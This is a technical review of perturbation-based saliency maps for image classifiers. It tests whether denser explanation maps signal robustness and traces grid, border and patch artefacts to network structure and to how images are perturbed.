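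The size of an explanation depends on what counts as preserving the prediction. ReX requires the original label to rank first, even at very low confidence. A minimal sufficient explanation (MSE) is a set of patches that keeps at least 90% of the full-image confidence and has no smaller subset that does. Kelly and colleagues object that such a set may not restore the original label. If the network has 30% confidence in "fox" on the full image, a set that gives "fox" 27% passes the test even if "hyena" gets 40%.

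A set of patches is minimal if the network can no longer recognise the object when any patch is removed from the set, but a smaller set may also work. For example, a network might recognise a bird from two patches of its head or from ten patches of its wing, and both sets could be minimal. Finding the smallest set is computationally intractable, so ReX returns an approximation. A denser result can therefore mean that the network needs more of the image or that the search missed a smaller set.

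### What a deletion set proves

A deletion set is a successful attack on the network. Let $D$ be a set of pixels, and suppose that replacing them with the reference image changes the label. An attacker who can choose any pixels and any values could make exactly the same replacement. If $\kappa(x)$ is the fewest pixels that an attacker must change in image $x$, then

$$\kappa(x) \le |D| .$$

A 224×224 image has 50,176 pixels. If a deletion set covers 1% of them, changing 502 pixels is enough to flip the label, which proves fragility under this kind of attack. If the set covers 40%, changing 20,070 pixels is enough, but changing far fewer, perhaps only five, might also be enough.

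The gap may exist because the optimiser missed a smaller deletion set, or because grey, blur or noise is a weak replacement. Suppose pixel values run from −1 to 1, with grey at 0, and a classifier adds up 100 pixels, each at 0.1. The score is 10, and the label changes when it falls below 5. Greying out a pixel lowers the score by 0.1, so the smallest deletion set has 51 pixels. An attacker who sets pixels to −1 lowers the score by 1.1 each time and needs to change only five.

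The bound counts changed pixels, but an optimised mask usually has intermediate values. A mask of 0.9 everywhere removes 10% of the image by the L1 norm of $1-m$, but it changes every pixel that differs from the reference. To get a valid count, a researcher has to round the mask to zeros and ones and check that the label still changes. A large drop in confidence is not enough, because the original class may still have the highest score.

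The bound still holds when a mask relies on adversarial evidence. A mask that flips the label by creating a confusing pattern in the sky is a poor explanation but a successful attack. Defences against such patterns can therefore make a map denser without making the network more robust. Wagner and colleagues show an explanation of the label "agama" on VGG-16 that was much sparser without their gradient filter, probably because the optimiser was free to add artificial structures. The size of a filtered deletion set is still an upper bound on $\kappa(x)$, but it may be a looser one.

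A deletion set changes a few pixels a lot, so it gives no useful bound for attacks that make faint changes to the whole image.

### Two toy classifiers

A small preservation set also proves that the network keeps its label when everything outside the set is removed at once, but it does not show how much damage an attacker can do inside the set. Two simple classifiers illustrate this difference.

The first is a vote over $n$ equal patches that keeps the label if at least $t$ are visible, so the smallest preservation set has $t$ patches. To change the label, an attacker has to leave at most $t-1$ patches visible, so the smallest deletion set has $n-t+1$. With $n = 49$ and $t = 7$, these sizes are 7 and 43.

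The second classifier is an OR of $k$ separate groups of $m$ patches each, and it keeps the label if at least one group is fully visible. Preserving the label therefore takes $m$ visible patches, all from one group, while changing it takes $k$ hidden patches, one from each group. A network that can recognise a bird from either its head or its wing resembles an OR of two groups.

The table also shows how often each classifier keeps its label when a random mask hides each patch independently with a probability of 10% or 50%.

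| Classifier | Preservation set | Deletion set | Label survives, 10% hidden | Label survives, 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of 49, needs 7 | 7 | 43 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Vote of 49, needs 43 | 43 | 7 | 79% | under 0.1% |
| OR of 7 groups of 7 | 7 | 7 | 99% | 5% |
| OR of 1 group of 7 | 7 | 1 | 48% | 1% |

A denser preservation set is associated with less robustness, and a denser deletion set with more. The associations run in opposite directions because the preservation set measures the least of the image that the classifier needs, while the deletion set measures the least that an attacker has to hide.

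Three of the classifiers have a preservation set of seven patches, but to change the label an attacker has to hide 43 patches in one, 7 in another and 1 in the third. The size of the preservation set alone is therefore a poor guide to the worst case, though in these examples it does give a guarantee for random masks. If a mask hides each patch independently with probability $q$, all $P$ patches in the preservation set stay visible with probability $(1-q)^P$, so the label survives at least that often. For $P = 7$ and $q = 10\%$, the guarantee is 48%. The single group only just meets it, while the vote that needs seven patches does far better because any seven are enough.

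Wagner and colleagues found that deletion masks were generally sparser than preservation masks. They attribute this to it being easier to push an image into a similar class, such as another breed of dog, than to build up enough evidence for a class from scratch. In the vote model, the deletion set is smaller than the preservation set only when the classifier needs more than half of the evidence patches, which puts it at the fragile end of the range. Real masks have soft values and come from an imperfect search, so this is a rough analogy.

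### When both sets grow

Wagner and colleagues saw denser maps for ResNet-50 and VGG-16 with both objectives. In the vote model, the two sizes always add up to

$$t + (n-t+1) = n+1 .$$

For a fixed $n$, one set can grow only if the other shrinks. If both grow, $n$ must have grown, so the evidence is spread over more patches.

A weaker version holds for any classifier that divides an image into $n$ patches. Let the smallest preservation set have $P$ patches and the smallest deletion set $D$. Hiding any $D-1$ patches leaves the label unchanged, since no deletion set is that small. The remaining $n-D+1$ patches are therefore always enough to preserve it. It follows that $P \le n-D+1$, or

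$$P + D \le n+1 .$$

We can leave patches that never affect the label out of $n$, so a classifier with $P = 15$ and $D = 31$ must use at least 45 patches.

A classifier that spreads its evidence over more patches can withstand a larger obstruction, but not necessarily the loss of a larger share of its evidence. If one classifier needs votes from 3 of 9 patches and another needs votes from 15 of 45, their deletion sets have 7 and 31 patches. The second therefore survives a ten-patch obstruction that could hide all the evidence used by the first. However, an attacker has to hide 78% of the first classifier's evidence and only 69% of the second's.

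These conclusions hold only for the smallest sets. A search that stops too early makes both sets look larger, and their sizes can then add up to more than $n+1$. If the optimiser works less well on ResNet-50 than on AlexNet, ResNet-50 can have denser maps for both objectives even if its evidence is no more widely spread.

### When an extra patch hurts

Both toy classifiers rely on the assumption that if a set of patches preserves the label, every larger set containing it does too. Under this assumption, every preservation set shares at least one patch with every deletion set, which is the simplest form of a formal duality between the two. The guarantee for random masks also relies on this assumption.

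Real networks break this assumption because an added patch can support a rival class. Suppose a dog's head gives "dog" 3 points, three patches of its body give "dog" 1 point each, and a ball gives "ball" 4 points. The network classifies the full picture as a dog, by 6 to 4. It also classifies the head alone as a dog, by 3 to 0, so the head is a preservation set. But if an attacker hides only the body, "ball" wins by 4 to 3, even though the network still answers "dog" when the body and the ball are both hidden.

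Extra pixels can lower a real network's score. In Fong and colleagues' porcupine example, the network gave a higher score to 15% of the image than to the whole image. The score rarely fell in their tests as more of the image was visible, but they optimised a separate mask for each size of visible area. Random masking and attacks produce other combinations of pixels, and a small preservation set doesn't guarantee that the network will keep its label on those.

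## The four-network comparison that raised the question

The idea that dense maps might indicate robust networks comes from two sentences in the supplement to Wagner and colleagues' 2019 paper. The paper mainly presented the FGVis method (short for "fine-grained visual explanation"), and the comparison of networks was a side result. How much the comparison shows depends on how FGVis makes its maps, because several steps can make a map denser even if the network is no more robust.

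### A mask value for every pixel and colour

An FGVis mask has a separate value for the red, green and blue of every pixel, so a 224×224 image has 150,528 mask values, compared with 784 in Meaningful Perturbation. The reference image is a uniform grey, the average colour of the training data.

The masks can follow very thin structures. For the label "fence", FGVis marked mainly the pixels of the fence. Wagner and colleagues also tried FGVis on photographs of retinas, where small red dots are the earliest sign of diabetic eye disease and often cover only a few pixels. When an overlap of 50% was required, FGVis found the dots in 86% of the images that contained them.

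### Filtering out adversarial evidence

With so many free values, the optimiser can easily create adversarial evidence. Wagner and colleagues' defence treats the activity of each unit in the network as a sign that some feature, such as an edge or part of an object, is present at a particular place. A unit may be active for the explanation only as far as it was for the original image. If $h(x)$ is the unit's activity on the original image and $h(e)$ its activity on the perturbed one, the rule is

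$$0 \le h(e) \le h(x) \ \text{ if } h(x) \ge 0, \qquad h(x) \le h(e) \le 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

The rule applies after every nonlinear function except the final softmax. Wagner and colleagues enforce it by filtering the gradients. When the program works backwards through the network, any unit outside its permitted range passes on a gradient of zero. A penalty term would add another weight to tune, and clipping the activities would change the network that FGVis is supposed to explain.

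Suppose a unit has an activity of 2 on the original image. If its activity on the perturbed image is 1.5, the gradient passes through. If the activity reaches 2.3, the program blocks the gradient, so the optimiser gets no signal through that unit to raise it further. This discourages invented features but doesn't rule them out, because the program doesn't clip the activity itself and a unit can still overshoot.

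To test the filter, Wagner and colleagues tried to produce explanations for objects that weren't in the picture. They used 1,000 ImageNet images that the network classified correctly with at least 99.5% confidence, and the target was usually the class with the lowest predicted probability. The search started from plain grey and added parts of the image, with no penalty on area. In a second test, they used a completely black image and tried 998 classes in turn. The table shows how often the search generated the false class.

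| Network | Photographs, no filter | Photographs, filter | Black image, no filter | Black image, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% |
| VGG-16 | 100% | 0.2% | 100% | 0.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% |

The 0.2% for VGG-16 corresponds to two images. The network had low confidence in the false class for both, and Wagner and colleagues assume that the images contained some real evidence for that class.

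This is strong evidence that the filter stops the optimiser from building an absent class from nothing. It is weaker evidence about the maps in the network comparison, which start from the full image. The optimiser can change the label of a full image by turning one breed of dog into a similar one, and a test with absent classes doesn't cover that. The unfiltered results don't help rank the networks, because the search without the filter is an attack that may make large changes, and all four networks failed every time.

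### The comparison

In their supplement, Wagner and colleagues show masks and explanations for AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, with two figures for the deletion objective and two for the preservation objective. Under both objectives, they found that the maps for ResNet-50 and VGG-16 were denser than those for the other two networks. They wrote that this "could be an indicator that these models are more robust" and that a detailed explanation would need further research. They did not specify what kind of robustness they meant.

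Wagner and colleagues also noticed a grid-like pattern in ResNet-50's maps, faintly visible even outside the object. VGG-16's maps often highlight the pixels along the image border and show more pronounced edges than the other networks' maps. Wagner and colleagues left a detailed investigation to later research, though earlier work on gradient maps had found the grid in ResNet and linked it to the network's structure.

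The grid and the highlighted border appear only in the two networks with the denser maps. A border five pixels wide covers 8.7% of a 224×224 image. If one network's map covers 10% of the image and another's covers 20%, such a border could account for most of the difference. To the extent that these patterns are artefacts, the density they add does not reflect evidence in the image.

### A judgement by eye

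Wagner and colleagues report no density measurements for any of the four networks. "More dense" is their visual impression of a few example images. Because the masks have soft values, that impression depends partly on how the figures display faint marks.

The FGVis paper had the material for a measurement on two of the networks. For a different experiment, it computed deletion masks for ResNet-50 and VGG-16 on all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set, but it used them only to calculate deletion scores. Both networks scored 0.064, compared with 0.108 and 0.098 for RISE. If the confidence stayed at 80% and then fell to zero all at once, a score of 0.064 would mean that the fall came after 8% of the pixels were removed. So even the networks with "dense" maps are quite fragile when the pixels selected by FGVis are removed. The paper gives no corresponding scores for AlexNet and GoogLeNet.

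Four networks are also a very small sample. There are only six ways to choose two of them, so an unrelated property that two of them share has a one in six chance of being shared by ResNet-50 and VGG-16. At least two other properties do separate this pair from AlexNet and GoogLeNet. One is normalisation, since AlexNet and the original GoogLeNet use local response normalisation and the other two don't. The other is accuracy, which *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) lists as 57% for AlexNet, 70% for GoogLeNet, 72% for VGG-16 and 76% for a later version of ResNet-50.

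### Robustness of the same networks

The FGVis paper does not compare the networks' robustness. Its closest experiment tests the effect of colour on VGG-16 alone. Preservation maps of school buses kept a lot of yellow, while those of minivans kept mainly edges, so Wagner and colleagues swapped the images' colour channels and ran the network again. Only 8% of 42 correctly classified school buses kept their label, compared with 83% of 21 minivans. The colour of the marked pixels, rather than their number, correctly suggested which change would break a prediction.

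Su and colleagues had already measured the adversarial robustness of these architectures. They attacked 18 ImageNet networks, including AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and the later ResNet-50, and looked for the smallest change that would produce a randomly chosen wrong label. AlexNet was the most robust. Their fitted line for the trade-off between accuracy and robustness gives a necessary change of about 3.8% of the brightness range for AlexNet and 2.6% for VGG-16. For this kind of robustness, the conjecture does not hold for its own examples, because AlexNet, which has sparse maps, was more robust than both networks with dense maps.

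The evidence from corrupted images is less clear. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) reports errors on corrupted images relative to AlexNet, which scores 100. ResNet-50 scores 76.7 and VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, scores 88.9. That fits the conjecture, but both networks also make fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images. When the benchmark counts only the additional errors that corruption causes, the results suggest that robustness declined from AlexNet to ResNet.

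### How the sparsity weight affects density

Wagner and colleagues chose the sparsity weight $\lambda$ separately for each map. Their program tried up to 13 values from $10^{-4}$ down to $10^{-10}$, starting with the highest, which gives the sparsest map. It stopped at the first value whose mask changed the label under the deletion objective, or kept the label in first place under the preservation objective. If the values are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, each is about a third of the previous one.

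This is better than using the same $\lambda$ for every network, but it makes density depend on the margin, the gap between the highest class score and the second highest. If a network gives two dog breeds almost equal scores, removing a few pixels is enough to change the label, while a network with a larger margin on the same photograph may need more pixels removed. Margins vary from image to image, so a few examples can't show which network usually has the larger one. The maps may also explain different labels, because FGVis normally explains whichever label each network ranks first.

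Tripling all of a network's scores can change the density of its maps without changing its robustness, and choosing $\lambda$ separately for each map doesn't remove this problem. If a network with two classes has 95% confidence in a picture, a copy with tripled scores has 99.99%. Under the deletion objective, the optimiser starts to remove a pixel only if the confidence falls by more than $\lambda$ per unit of mask removed. The slope of the confidence is proportional to $p(1-p)$ times the scale of the scores:

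$$0.95 \times 0.05 \times 1 \approx 0.05, \qquad 0.99985 \times 0.00015 \times 3 \approx 0.0004 .$$

The copy's slope is about 100 times smaller, so the search has to go about four steps further down the list of $\lambda$ values before the mask starts to change. The penalty per pixel is then so low that the mask also removes pixels that hardly matter, which makes the copy's deletion map denser.

The effect should be weaker under the preservation objective, because that search ends near the point where the label is about to lose first place, and both networks' confidence there is around 50%. Wagner and colleagues saw denser maps under both objectives, and differences in confidence could explain the denser deletion maps more easily than the denser preservation maps.

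The gradient filter might also affect the networks differently, since it made at least one VGG-16 map much denser. It acts after each of 7 layers in AlexNet, 15 in VGG-16, 49 in ResNet-50 and 57 in GoogLeNet. The number of filtered layers alone doesn't explain the result, because GoogLeNet has the most and its maps were among the sparse ones.

### Confidence on photographs and on grey

Wagner and colleagues used the entropy of each network's output to measure how uncertain its predictions are on several kinds of image. The entropy is calculated with natural logarithms and reaches its maximum of 6.91 when all 1,000 classes are equally likely. The figures are averages over 1,000 images, except for the grey image, of which there is only one.

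| Image | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | 1.73 | 1.09 | 1.06 | 0.67 |
| Uniform grey | 6.90 | 4.08 | 6.31 | 5.09 |
| Weak noise | 5.11 | 4.62 | 5.59 | 4.56 |
| Strong noise | 2.61 | 4.67 | 4.38 | 4.07 |
| Slightly blurred photograph | 3.67 | 3.15 | 4.08 | 2.38 |
| Heavily blurred photograph | 4.56 | 4.09 | 4.83 | 3.22 |

On ordinary photographs, the two networks with denser maps have the lowest entropy, so they tend to be the most confident. This supports confidence as an explanation for the difference between ResNet-50's and AlexNet's maps. Confidence doesn't explain why VGG-16's maps looked denser than GoogLeNet's, because the two networks' entropies differ by only 0.03, while entropy varies by more than 1 from photograph to photograph.

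A good reference image should make all classes about equally likely. Grey does this almost perfectly for AlexNet, whose output entropy of 6.90 on a grey image corresponds to about 990 equally likely classes. The equivalent number is about 550 for VGG-16, 160 for ResNet-50 and only 60 for GoogLeNet. When FGVis greys out parts of an image for GoogLeNet, it therefore moves the image towards one for which certain classes already have higher probabilities than others.

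Under the deletion objective, such a favoured class can overtake the original label before the mask has removed much evidence, which makes the map sparser. Under the preservation objective, the remaining pixels have to outweigh the favoured class, which makes the map denser (unless that class is the label itself). GoogLeNet and AlexNet both had sparse maps under both objectives, and grey is almost completely blank for AlexNet. The choice of grey therefore can't explain the whole pattern, but it adds an error of unknown size that differs between networks.

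No other reference in the table solves the problem. Wagner and colleagues chose grey because it takes little computation and gives the highest entropy for three of the four networks. Strong noise gives higher entropy than grey for GoogLeNet, but for AlexNet it gives an entropy equivalent to an even spread over only 14 classes.

### Later work

No published study appears to have tested the conjecture. The abstract of Wagner's dissertation, *Robust and Interpretable Visual Perception Using Deep Neural Networks* (2023), covers both robust perception and the explanation method but does not connect robustness with the density of the maps.

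*HyenaPixel* (Spravil, Houben and Behnke, 2024) seems to be the only later paper that uses FGVis to compare architectures. Behnke also co-wrote the FGVis paper. *HyenaPixel* shows deletion maps of one photograph of a dog for VGG, ResNet and several newer networks with designs based on transformers, including ConvNeXt. The newer networks had smoother and denser maps, and ResNet again had the grid pattern. The paper does not relate density to robustness. Spravil and colleagues raised the mask values to the seventh power to make the marks easier to see, so the apparent density depends partly on the display. A mask value of 0.9, which removes only 10% of a pixel, appears as 0.48.

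Other explanation methods rank the networks differently. *Using KL-divergence to focus Deep Visual Explanation* (2017) found that VGG-16 concentrates on a smaller area than AlexNet, the reverse of what Wagner and colleagues saw. This was also a visual judgement on a few images, but the paper interpreted it in the opposite way, connecting the smaller area with VGG-16's greater reliability.

Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026), in *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, measured the density of explanation maps instead of judging it by eye. They trained VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small ConvNeXt on subsets of ImageNet with 80 classes each and saved versions with accuracies from about 10% to 80%. They made the maps with Grad-CAM, which weights each feature map of the last convolutional layer by its gradient and combines them into a coarse map. VGG-16 had the sparsest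 maps and ConvNeXt the densest, with ResNet-50 in between. VGG-16's maps also became much sparser as its accuracy rose during training, so density can change a lot while the architecture stays the same. Göller and colleagues call some of the explanations "robust", meaning that the maps are stable under small changes to the image. They did not test whether the predictions were also stable.

Kelly and colleagues' preservation sets also conflict with the FGVis comparison. The sets were larger for Inception networks, GoogLeNet's successors, than for ResNets, whereas GoogLeNet's FGVis maps were sparser than ResNet-50's. In all fifteen models, the sets were larger on average for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones. For one ConvNeXt model, they averaged 12% of the image when the label was wrong and 7.5% when it was right. Dense preservation maps can therefore accompany mistakes,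 which makes it hard to treat density as a general sign of robustness.

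## Artefacts that come from the network's structure

The grid pattern in ResNet-50's maps doesn't seem to depend on what the network has learned. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, saw grid-like textures in gradient-based maps of both a trained ResNet-50 and one with random weights. A network with random weights hasn't learned anything, so the pattern probably comes from the way the layers connect. Most of the evidence points to the steps that shrink the image.

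### Positions that a stride skips

A convolution with stride 2 cuts the number of positions by 75%, as *Learning strides in convolutional neural networks* (2022) points out, but it can still use all of its input. A 3×3 kernel that moves two positions at a time covers every position, whereas the stride-2 1×1 kernels in ResNet-50's skip connections miss three in four.

*Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2018, a different team from ResNet's designers) describes the same flaw in the main path of the original ResNet-50. When the network first halves the grid's width and height between stages, the input has 56×56 = 3,136 positions, and the kernels on both paths use the same 784 of them. Nothing later in the network depends on the other 2,352, so their gradient is exactly zero.

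The network still uses the whole image, because earlier layers have mixed each position with its neighbours. But some pixels have more routes to the output than others.

He et al. fixed the main path by moving the stride to the 3×3 kernel, which raised accuracy on ImageNet from 76.2% to 76.7%. They fixed the skip connection by putting a 2×2 average-pooling layer before the 1×1 kernel and setting the kernel's stride to 1, which added another 0.3 points. The gains suggest that the ignored positions held useful information.

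Moving the stride to a 3×3 kernel fills the holes but leaves the coverage uneven. As Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) explain in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, the backward pass sends the gradient through the same windows as the forward pass, so an input that lies in more windows tends to receive more gradient. If the kernel size is not a multiple of the stride, neighbouring inputs lie in different numbers of windows, and the gradient can form a checkerboard.

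The table gives the number of windows that contain each position away from the border. The pattern repeats at an interval equal to the layer's stride times the strides of all earlier layers.

| Step | Where it occurs | Windows per position | Repeats every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 convolution, stride 2 | first layer of ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet | 9, 12 or 16 | 2 pixels |
| 3×3 max pooling, stride 2 | after ResNet-50's first layer | 1, 2 or 4 | 4 pixels |
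| 1×1 convolution, stride 2 | ResNet-50's skip connections, and its main path in the original version | 0 or 1 | 8, 16 and 32 pixels |
| 3×3 convolution, stride 2 | ResNet-50's main path in later versions | 1, 2 or 4 | 8, 16 and 32 pixels |
| 2×2 pooling, stride 2 | VGG-16 | 1 | no pattern from coverage |

GoogLeNet has the same kind of first layer as ResNet-50, but Wagner and colleagues mention a grid only for ResNet-50. So uneven coverage in the first layer is probably not enough to produce a visible grid.

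Wagner et al. and Nie et al. both call their network only "ResNet-50", so it is unclear where the stride was in its main path. This matters less because the skip connections have the flaw in both the original and the later version.

### Skip connections or downsampling

Nie and colleagues suggested that skip connections cause the grid, after comparing ResNet-50 with VGG-16, which has no skip connections and showed no grid. They called this a conjecture and left the analysis to future work. Wagner and colleagues repeated the idea without testing it. The comparison can't establish that skip connections are the cause, because the two networks also shrink the image in different ways.

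Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, suspected the downsampling instead. She made maps from individual layers by multiplying each unit's activity by its gradient. To measure how disruptive a map's texture was, she used maps made for other images to remove pixels from a given image until its label changed. Since these maps were unrelated to the image, the damage came mostly from their texture.

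On VGG-16, maps from every layer behaved similarly, and the program could remove about 10% of the image signal before the label changed. On ResNet-50, the maps were most disruptive in the layers just before each downsampling step, except the first layer, which is followed by max pooling. Her ResNet-50 has the stride in the last convolution of each block, and she concluded that downsampling without pooling creates fine artefacts. She recommended max pooling but didn't test this by changing the pooling in either network. She also listed skip connections among the factors that needed more study.

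The closest thing to a direct test supports the opposite advice about max pooling. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) followed the gradient backwards through ResNet50V2, a revised ResNet-50, and measured how much of it consisted of fine patterns. In both a trained and an untrained network, the amount jumped at each downsampling step and changed little in between. When they replaced max pooling and strided convolutions with average pooling, the checkerboard became much weaker. The skip connections remained, so they can't be the whole cause.

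VGG-16 also had checkerboards in its gradients, although its pooling windows cover every position exactly once. Max pooling passes the whole gradient to the largest value in the window. If a window holds the values 1, 5, 2 and 3 and its output has a gradient of 0.8, the 5 receives 0.8 and the others receive nothing. Average pooling would give each of the four values 0.2.

Muzellec and colleagues also attribute the artefacts in ResNet to max pooling, but this may be partly a matter of naming. In the Keras library's ResNet50V2, the skip connections shrink the grid with a max-pooling layer whose window is a single position. With a stride of 2, this layer simply keeps one position in four. If they used this version, the effect they attribute to max pooling in ResNet comes from striding.

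The conflict with Grabska-Barwińska's advice may come from a difference in what was measured. Max pooling sends the gradient only to the most active unit, which leaves holes in a map of the gradient alone. It also means that multiplying the gradient by activity, as she did, gives a map of where the network found a feature.

Both accounts of the grid could be partly right, with strides creating the pattern and skip connections preserving it. Suppose the gradient along a row is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, because the next layer reads every second position. A single stride-1 convolution with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ erases the pattern by turning every value into 0.5. A skip connection adds the original row back, which gives 1.5, 0.5, 1.5, 0.5. After a second such block the values are 2.5 and 1.5, and after a third they are 4.5 and 3.5. The pattern still fades relative to the average value, but much more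 slowly than without skip connections.

Muzellec and colleagues' measurements fit this. Between downsampling steps, the fine patterns faded in VGG-16 but stayed about as strong in ResNet. It would also explain why Wagner and colleagues saw a grid in ResNet-50's masks but not in VGG-16's, even though both networks' gradients have checkerboards.

Comparing four versions of one network would separate the accounts. The versions would be with and without skip connections, each using either strided 1×1 convolutions or average pooling. The grid should appear in both versions with skip connections if those cause it, and in both strided versions if striding does. If strides create the grid and skip connections preserve it, it should be clearest in the version with both. For gradient maps, the networks wouldn't need training, since the pattern appears with random weights. The grid's spacing would also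 help locate its source, since a pattern that repeats every 2 pixels points to the first layer, and one that repeats every 8 pixels points to the first stage change.

So far the evidence favours downsampling as the source of the artefacts. ConvNeXt has skip connections, as ResNet does, but its map looked smoother than ResNet's in Spravil and colleagues' comparison, though that was for a single photograph.

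### Why fine masks show the grid and coarse masks hide it

FGVis changes each pixel's mask value according to its gradient. For an image $x$, a reference image $r$ and the perturbed image $e$, the derivative of the score with respect to the mask at pixel $u$ is

$$\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial m_u} = (x_u - r_u)\,\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial e_u}.$$

Any grid pattern in the gradient on the right therefore passes directly into the mask. FGVis filters gradients to prevent adversarial evidence, but this filter doesn't remove the grid, and FGVis has no smoothness term that would.

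The sparsity penalty can even sharpen the grid. Suppose neighbouring pixels differ only in how many first-layer windows contain them, so their gradients are in the ratio 9:12:16. If the penalty for removing a pixel is 10 on the same scale, the deletion mask removes the pixels at 12 and 16 and keeps those at 9. A mild difference in gradient then becomes a regular pattern in which one pixel in four is kept.

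Coarse masks average the pattern away. In Meaningful Perturbation, each value of the 28×28 mask controls a patch of about 8×8 pixels, and its gradient is a weighted sum over that patch. Patterns that repeat every 2, 4 or 8 pixels mostly cancel out, but one that repeats every 16 or 32 could remain. RISE uses mask cells more than 30 pixels wide and shifts them at random, so even the widest of these patterns should disappear.

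Muzellec and colleagues confirmed on 1,000 images that maps from RISE, the sliding square and two similar methods contained much less fine detail than gradient maps of the same network. Because this difference comes from the methods, a smooth RISE map is not evidence that the network treats neighbouring pixels equally.

### Highlighted borders

VGG-16's highlighted borders probably have a different cause, the zeros that pad each layer's input. Only 1.8% of the windows in the first convolutional layer include any padding, compared with 27% in the last three, which work on a 14×14 grid.

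In the first layer, a pixel in the middle of the image lies in nine windows, an edge pixel in six and a corner pixel in four. If only this count mattered, border pixels would have less influence than central ones, which is the opposite of what Wagner and colleagues saw.

A better candidate is the artificial edge where the picture meets the padding. The networks receive images with the average colour subtracted, so zero padding is grey. A bright sky at the top of a photograph therefore forms a sharp edge with the padding, and a kernel that detects edges will respond to it. FGVis also replaces removed pixels with grey, so removing the outermost row has the same effect on the first layer as moving the padding, and the artificial edge, one pixel inwards. Whether this raises or lowers the class score depends on the learned weights.

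Padding can distort what a network detects. Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Pad*, show that it can systematically strengthen or weaken activity at certain places in a feature map. Small objects can go undetected in the weakened areas, which they call blind spots. They trace much of the problem to uneven padding, where the kernel covers the padding on one side of the input but never reaches it on the other.

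Uneven padding can't explain the highlighted borders in VGG-16's maps, because that network's padded convolutions all have stride 1, so the kernel reaches the padding on both sides. Uneven padding does occur in ResNet-50, where the first layer pads a 224-pixel side to 230 pixels and a 7-pixel kernel moving in steps of 2 stops one pixel short of the end. The same happens at its max-pooling layer and, in later versions, at every 3×3 convolution with stride 2. An input with 225-pixel sides would avoid the problem at all of these layers.

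Ordinary padding is still a plausible cause, and Grabska-Barwińska found a hint of it. She split VGG-16's score for a photograph of a gazelle into contributions from different parts of the network. In most layers the contributions centred on the animal, but those from the biases of the last convolutional layer (constants the layer adds to its outputs) were strongest around the edges of the image. This evidence comes from one photograph and one layer, and it doesn't explain why AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, which also use padding, didn't show the same highlight. A simple test would be to retrain VGG-16 with padding that mirrors the image instead of adding zeros.

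### Patches in vision transformers

Vision transformers produce their own artefact: blocks the size of the patches they cut the image into. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, compared ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a transformer with patches of 16×16 pixels, and the transformer's maps consistently showed these blocks. The maps are gradient maps that show which parts of a training image influenced the prediction for a test image.

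Bacha and George attribute this to the first step, which turns each patch into a list of numbers separately. Adjacent pixels on either side of a patch boundary enter the network through different patches, so their gradients can differ abruptly. Uneven coverage can't be the reason, because the patches don't overlap and every pixel enters exactly once. The transformer also has skip connections, but the blocks are the same size as the patches. The comparison was made by eye and did not use perturbation masks, but it is another case in which how a network divides its input leaves a visible pattern in the map.

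### Whether the grid is an artefact

The gradient is the exact rate at which the output changes as a pixel's value changes. If a gradient map has larger values at every second pixel, forming a grid, the network really is more sensitive to very small changes at those pixels. The grid is still an artefact because it comes from the network's wiring rather than from evidence in the image. If the photograph moves one pixel to the right, evidence such as a dog's eye moves with it, but a grid caused by the strides stays fixed to the frame.

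The fine patterns are also of little use for predicting the effect of larger changes to the image. When Muzellec and colleagues filtered them out of the gradient and recomputed the maps, the insertion score minus the deletion score for the plain gradient map on ResNet-50 rose from 0.18 to 0.28. The filtered gradient also predicted the effect of small changes almost as well as the original did.

FGVis masks are harder to dismiss because they are made by removing pixels, and removing the pixels they select does make the network's confidence collapse. But removing a scattered pattern of pixels can damage a prediction wherever the pattern lies. In a control experiment, Muzellec and colleagues compared random maps that marked a single smooth blob with random maps that scattered the same pixels over the image. The blobs had a deletion score (lower is better) of 0.205 and the scattered maps 0.138,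 close to the 0.127 of a real gradient map. A low deletion score therefore doesn't prove that the pixels on the FGVis grid matter more than those between them. A researcher could test this by shifting the grid by one pixel to remove the pixels in between instead. If the confidence falls just as fast, the damage comes from the texture of the pattern. If it falls more slowly, the network does rely more on the original positions.

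The grid complicates any measurement of the map's density. Wagner and colleagues also saw it faintly outside the object. If an object fills 30% of the image and the grid marks one pixel in four elsewhere, a threshold low enough to include these faint pixels adds 17.5 percentage points to the density. Inside the object, the grid lowers the density because it leaves gaps that a smoother map would fill.

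If the network really relies on the grid, that is a weakness. When 100 pixels contribute equally to a score, an attacker has to grey out 50 of them to halve it, but if only 25 of those pixels contribute, greying out 13 is enough.

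## Artefacts that come from how the image is perturbed

A black patch over part of a photograph hides evidence, but it also adds a dark shape with sharp edges that a classifier can respond to, so a perturbation map made with such patches can partly reflect the classifier's response to the patches themselves. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out parts of a flatworm picture, and ResNet-50 labelled the result a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which parts they had hidden.

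An effect like this makes a comparison of networks unfair if it changes map density more in some networks than in others. An equal change across all the networks would leave their order the same.

### Blank patches as evidence for another class

Jain and colleagues call the effect missingness bias. They measured it on 10,000 ImageNet photographs by removing 16×16-pixel patches, one after another, from the input of ResNet-50 and of ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. They blacked out the patches for ResNet-50 because a convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels. A transformer works on a set of patches, each tagged with its position, so they could leave patches out.

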